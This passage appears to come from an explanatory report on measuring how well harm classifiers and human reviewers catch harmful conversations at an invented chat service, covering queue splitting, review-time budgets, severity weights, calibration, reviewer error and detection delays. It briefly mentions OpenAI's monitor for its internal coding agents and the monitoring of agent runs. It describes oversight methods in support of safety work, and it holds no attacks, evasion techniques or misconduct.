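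| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original p-value | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Multiplied by | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Three prompts seemed to differ from A, but only one still does after the correction.

The correction must cover every comparison the developer made, not just those in the report. Chandrahas applied it to nine language models' scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After he corrected for all of them, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. He had only total scores, so he could not compare the models question by question. A paired test, which does this, might have found some of those gaps significant.

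Running one classifier several times does not add comparisons or cases. In one of its checks, *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, takes the majority result of three runs for each test case. It then applies the exact McNemar test to those results, with Holm's correction for six comparisons fixed in advance. The service could do the same with a language model whose flags change from run to run, and then confirm the winning prompt on data from a later week.

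### Sharing the queue between two classifiers

Together, A and B find 25 of the 40 harms, or 62.5%, more than either finds alone. Doctors use the same approach when they treat a patient as positive if either of two tests is positive, which *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls the "believe the positive" rule. But if the lists share 100 conversations, reviewers would have to read 300 flags a week, and the service has capacity for only 200.

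It could instead take the top 100 from each classifier. Suppose A's first 100 flags reach 14 distinct harms, B's first 100 reach 19, and nine harms are in both groups:

| Queue of 200 flags | Distinct harms found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A's top 200 | 17 | 42.5% |
| B's top 200 | 22 | 55% |
| Top 100 from each | 24 | 60% |

B's second hundred flags find only three new harms, while A's first hundred find five that B's first hundred missed. Reviewing A's first hundred instead of B's second hundred therefore finds two more harms without adding reviews. Conversations on both lists also need only one review, so reviewers can use the freed places to go further down either list.

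*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes a different kind of mixture, which helps when curves cross even if the two classifiers find the same harms. Suppose the budget is 250 flags, at which A finds 62 harmful conversations and the loose classifier finds 63. The service could send a random three quarters of its traffic to A and the rest to the loose classifier. It would set A's threshold at the level that would raise 200 flags on the full traffic, and the loose classifier's at the level that would raise 400. On average, this raises 250 flags and finds 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 76 = 64 harmful conversations. The gain is small, and because each conversation is scored by only one classifier, this mixture doesn't benefit when the two can recognise different harms.

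The service can start by splitting the queue evenly between the two lists, then move places from one to the other as long as the added flags reveal more new harms than the dropped ones. As with a threshold, it should choose the split on one set of weeks and measure its results on another. If B already finds nearly every harm that A finds, the places given to A will mostly show reviewers schemes they have already seen.

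## Allowing for severity, reviewers' time and reviewers' mistakes

Using a budget of 200 flags means assuming that every flag takes equally long to read, every harm matters equally and reviewers recognise every harm they see. Dropping these assumptions changes how many harms the invented service catches, and sometimes which classifier it should choose.

### A budget in hours

At six minutes each, 200 flags take 20 hours to read. Reviewers also need breaks. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that modifies hateful text to protect the people who moderate it, cites a standard recommendation of 7.5 minutes' rest after 50 minutes of reviewing. With those breaks, 20 hours of reading takes about 23 hours of paid time. A team with 20 paid hours would get through about 174 flags.

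Long transcripts can add many hours of review without adding flags. If 20 of the 200 flags were agents' runs that took an hour each, and the other 180 took six minutes each, the total would be 38 hours. For models that operate a computer, Anthropic shortens this work by summarising their activity in stages, so that people can look at concerning patterns. A reviewer who reads only a summary can miss whatever it leaves out, so the service should measure reviewers' accuracy on the material they actually read.

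Reading time also depends on how precisely a flag locates the problem. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates checks on US food-assistance payments, where states with an error rate of 6% or more will soon have to pay part of the benefits. In one method, reviewers search cases that a risk score marks as suspicious, spending 10 minutes on each part of a case. Another method adds AI flags that point to specific discrepancies, which take 5 minutes each to check. Getting below 6% cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone, at the median, and three times as much even when the scores identified every case with an error. The simulation assumes these times, along with success rates of 80% for checking flags and 50% for searches. Still, a classifier that highlights the suspicious message could save the invented service more time than one that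 ranks conversations slightly better.

### Harm caught per minute

With a budget in hours, reviewers should start where they expect to catch the most harm per minute. If conversation $i$ is harmful with probability $p_i$, its harm has severity weight $v_i$ and it takes $t_i$ minutes to read, then

$$\text{priority}_i = \frac{p_i v_i}{t_i}.$$

This gives the same order as the score when severity and reading time are constant. Suppose the service also has a supply of flagged agent runs, 70% of them harmful, that take an hour each:

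| | Share harmful | Minutes each | Harms found per hour | The same, if an agent's harm counts as three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first 100 flags | 46% | 6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| A's second 100 flags | 14% | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Agent runs | 70% | 60 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The agent runs are more likely to contain harm than most of A's flags, but reading 20 of them would take the whole week and find only 14 harms, compared with 60 from reading A's 200 flags. If an agent's harm counts as three ordinary ones, the best plan is to read A's first 100 flags and ten agent runs, which would find 53 harms with a weighted total of 67.

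This rule works well when each transcript takes a small part of the available review time. Otherwise a long transcript may not fit into the time left, and a different combination of transcripts may catch more.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. Sensitivity at a fixed number of flags depends only on the order of the scores, but once the scores are divided by minutes, their size matters too. Suppose a classifier gives two conversations scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and reading them takes 12 and 6 minutes. The scores suggest that reviewers would find more harm per minute by reading the shorter one. But if the true probabilities are 50% and 10%, they would find more per minute by reading the longer one.

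Overconfidence of this kind is common. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The models' average confidence was 94%, but they were right 74% of the time. Adjusting each model's confidence scores with a single number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing their order.

### Severity classes and weights

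Suppose the service sorts the week's 40 distinct harms into three classes before it compares classifiers A and B:

| Class | Distinct harms | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 28 | 10 | 17 |
| Serious | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Extreme | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 17 | 22 |

B finds more harms overall, but it misses both extreme ones. To combine the classes in a single figure, the service can divide the total weight of the harms found by the total weight of all harms. The result depends on the weights:

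| Weights for minor, serious and extreme harms | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 42.5% | 55% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 58% | 41% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 79% | 20% |

B leads as long as an extreme harm counts for less than 3.5 minor ones. Anyone who has seen the results can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weights, so the service should set the weights before it sees the results. A weight of 100 means that the service would miss 99 minor harms to catch one extreme harm, and whoever sets that weight should be willing to state this trade-off openly.

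Heavy weights also make the total less reliable. Forty harms with weights of 1, 10 and 100 provide roughly as much information as five equally weighted harms, by the effective sample size formula used earlier for Pinterest's sampling. Nearly all of A's lead in the last row comes from two events.

Extreme harms should therefore be reported on a separate line, with their own interval. A caught two of two (exact 95% interval 16% to 100%), and B caught none of two (0% to 84%). The intervals overlap so much that the data barely favour A. At two extreme harms a week, there would be about 100 in a year, enough for a margin of about ten percentage points either way if the harms are independent. Until then, the service can report the count and test both classifiers on planted examples.

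The weight on misses relative to false alarms can also reverse a ranking. Hu calculates a cost for each model from its false-alarm rate $f$, its miss rate $m$, the prevalence $\pi$ and the cost $\lambda$ of a miss relative to a false alarm:

$$\text{cost} = (1-\pi)f + \pi\lambda m.$$

At a prevalence of 5%, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error total if a miss counts the same as a false alarm, but Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest if a miss counts five times as much. OLMo misses 54% of harmful items and falsely flags 10% of harmless ones, while Qwen misses 9% and falsely flags 19%. At the invented service's prevalence of 0.1%, OLMo would have a lower total than Qwen unless a miss counted about 190 times as much as a false alarm. The service couldn't use either model at these thresholds, since even OLMo would raise nearly 10,000 false flags a week, so it needs a limit on reading time as well as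 a weighted error total.

### Whether a reviewer can fix the problem

Finding a harm is of limited use if the reviewer can't do anything about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, include this in the ranking. They consider AI assistants whose answers people check before users see them. They multiply the risk $r$ that an answer is wrong by the ease of correcting it, $c$, and its impact, $h$, then divide by the cost of review, $q$:

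$$\text{review value} = \frac{r\,c\,h}{q}.$$

Their benchmark contains 720 answers about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them with deliberate errors of five types. The team assigned each error type a value for ease and a value for impact, and treated every review as taking the same effort. A changed number has an ease of 1 and an impact of 1, because the source shows the correct number. A claim that overstates its scope has an ease of 0.09 and an impact of 2, because the source may not point to one clear correction.

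With 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers, the two rankings gave these results:

| | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers still wrong after review and repair | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Wrong answers not reviewed, weighted by impact | 54.9% | 66.8% |

Both rankings found about as many of the 360 wrong answers as 144 reviews allow, but the review-value ranking found about 102 that could be repaired and the risk ranking about 43. High-impact errors tended to be hard to correct, so ranking by review value left more of them unreviewed, as the bottom row shows. In one run, it selected none of the claims that overstated their scope for review.

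The gain depends heavily on the assumptions. In the main test, fixed rules decided which errors were repairable, and no human reviewer repaired anything. These rules depend on the same error types as the ease values. Each ease value is the product of two ratings, one for how clearly the source shows what to correct and one for how clear the correction is. When Park and colleagues added 0.2 to these ratings, the share still wrong rose from 71.6% to 88.8%, slightly worse than the result of ranking by risk. With random changes of up to 0.3 in either direction, ranking by review value still did better in 84% of trials.

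The gap also depends on the risk score. When the team used a different score, ranking by risk left 76.7% of wrong answers uncorrected and ranking by review value left 66.7%, a gap of 10 points instead of 16.5.

The argument is sound for a team that can only correct answers. It applies less well to the invented service, where a reviewer can close an account whether the user wanted a weapon or a fraudulent letter. The repair measure doesn't count the benefit of closing an account, or of withholding an answer that nobody can correct. If the service ranks by ease of action, it should reserve some review hours for severe harms that are difficult to resolve, or reviewers may never see them.

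### Reviewing the least certain cases

Some queues are meant to correct a classifier's decisions rather than find harms. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a system that automatically rejects items scoring below one threshold, accepts those above a higher one and sends the rest to people.

If the score is a calibrated probability $p$ of harm and the software picks the more likely answer, the software is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. A perfect reviewer would correct those errors, so reviewing the items closest to 50% improves accuracy most. Reviewing items with a 95% probability of harm is a poor use of time by this measure, because the software would be wrong about only 5% of them.

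At the invented service, almost every conversation has a probability of harm below 50%, where $\min(p,1-p)$ equals $p$, so looking for harm and looking for uncertain cases give the same order. The two orders differ only in where they place conversations above 50%. Suppose 20 of A's flags each have a 95% probability of harm. Reviewers looking for harm would start with these and find about 19 harmful conversations. Reviewers looking for uncertain cases would put them below most of A's second hundred flags, 14% of which are harmful. Putting them there makes sense if software closes those 20 accounts automatically and the service accepts about one wrong closure. If nothing happens until a person reads the flag, the service could leave about 19 of its most obvious harms unread.

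In Hu's results on uncertainty-based review, sending people the half of the items that models were least confident about lowered the average error rate from 26% on all items to 15% on the remaining half. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo-2-7B's was still 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong. These error rates cover only the decisions left to software, so they don't show how many harms reviewers would find.

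### From a flag to a caught harm

Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If the invented service's reviewers instead recognise 90% of the harmful conversations they read, the service catches

$$100 \times 0.60 \times 0.90 = 54$$

of its 100 harmful conversations. A's sensitivity is still 60%, but the service's is 54%. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. If they wrongly confirm 5% of A's 140 false flags, seven innocent conversations join the 54 harmful ones.

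The number of distinct harms that reviewers miss depends on how they work. If they judge every flag separately and their mistakes are independent, they will almost certainly recognise any harm with several flags, and they catch about 16 of A's 17 distinct harms. If they make one decision for each merged case, they catch about 15.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation shows how imperfect correction affects a whole system. He assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the case documents and that reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors, so 64% of visible errors get fixed. Of the 27 states and districts that started with an error rate of 6% or more, the following numbers got below it:

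| | AI flags alone | AI flags with risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 | 27 |

Poor detection and poor correction do equal damage with AI flags alone, but poor correction does slightly more in the combined system. Reviewers in that system search only the unflagged cases, so they may find an error that AI missed, but they don't return to a flagged error they failed to correct. A chat service has the same weakness if it treats a dismissed flag as proof of innocence. It could instead reopen the case when the account receives another flag.

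### Rare harms and reviewers' attention

Reviewers' sensitivity may depend on the classifier, because it affects how rare targets are among the conversations they review. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, miss rates have reached 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

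Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

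The prevalence that matters for a reviewer is the share of harmful conversations in the queue, which is 30% for A and 8% for the loose classifier at its original threshold. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the harms in A's queue but only 70% in the loose classifier's. Even with enough staff to read all 1,089 of the loose classifier's flags, the service would catch 63 harms, instead of the 81 it would catch if reviewers still recognised 90%. That is nine more than with A, but the review would take 109 hours instead of 20. Reviewers could miss an even larger share of harms in a random sample of unflagged conversations, where only about one in 2,500 is harmful.

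These percentages are invented, and the direction of the effect is uncertain for text. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used visual search, while a reviewer of conversations mostly judges meaning. In classification tasks without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite and widen their idea of the target as it becomes rarer. Feedback after each decision made the shift towards "absent" larger. The service should therefore measure the effect in its own reviewers.

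One way to measure how often reviewers miss harmful conversations is to mix known harmful cases into the queue. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and US screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Reviewing 20 such cases a week would take the invented service two hours. If reviewers caught 18, their measured sensitivity would be 90%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%, so the service would need to combine several weeks of results for a more precise estimate.

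Adding known cases to the review queue may also help reviewers detect others. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the real trials. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, and false alarms did not noticeably increase. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. A queue seeded only with fraud cases might therefore do little to help reviewers detect weapons requests.

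Inattention probably contributes to these misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of them to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Telling reviewers which harms matter most may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but a target's frequency affected detection more than its reward did.

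A second reader can catch some mistakes, but this takes time away from other flags. If two reviewers each recognise 90% of harms independently, together they recognise 99%. But in 20 hours they can read only A's first 100 flags twice, so they catch about 46 harms instead of the 54 they would catch with single readings. A second reading makes more sense for flags that could involve an extreme harm.

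The service should also have two people separately read the same small random sample to measure how often they disagree. Experts can differ widely, as the radiologists who marked the LUNA16 lung scans did. Hu found close agreement between two AI judges, but that can't replace this check because it doesn't show how consistently people would apply the same policy.

### Time to detection

A reviewer may read a flag only after the harm is done. Time to detection should therefore run from the start of the harm to the moment someone recognises it, including the wait for the classifier and the wait in the queue. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a severity level. Those 30 minutes don't include the session itself or the time a suspicious case waits for a person.

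An average over detected harms can mislead because it leaves out the misses. A classifier that stopped detecting slow, difficult cases would appear faster. The service should instead report the share of all harms that it has recognised by certain times:

| Time since the harmful conversation began | Recognised, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One hour | 8 |
| One day | 37 |
| One week | 54 |

The median time to recognition for the 54 recognised harms is less than a day, but the service takes more than a day to recognise half of all 100 harms. It can also report how many harms it stopped before they were complete, which is the better measure when detecting a harm late does not prevent any of it.

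Faster detection can lower a classifier's measured sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer recognises the fraud campaign after its third conversation and closes the accounts, so the other 22 conversations never happen. The week then has 78 harmful conversations, of which A flags 38. Its sensitivity by conversation falls from 60% to 49%, although the service has prevented most of the campaign. Its sensitivity by distinct harm remains 17 out of 40.
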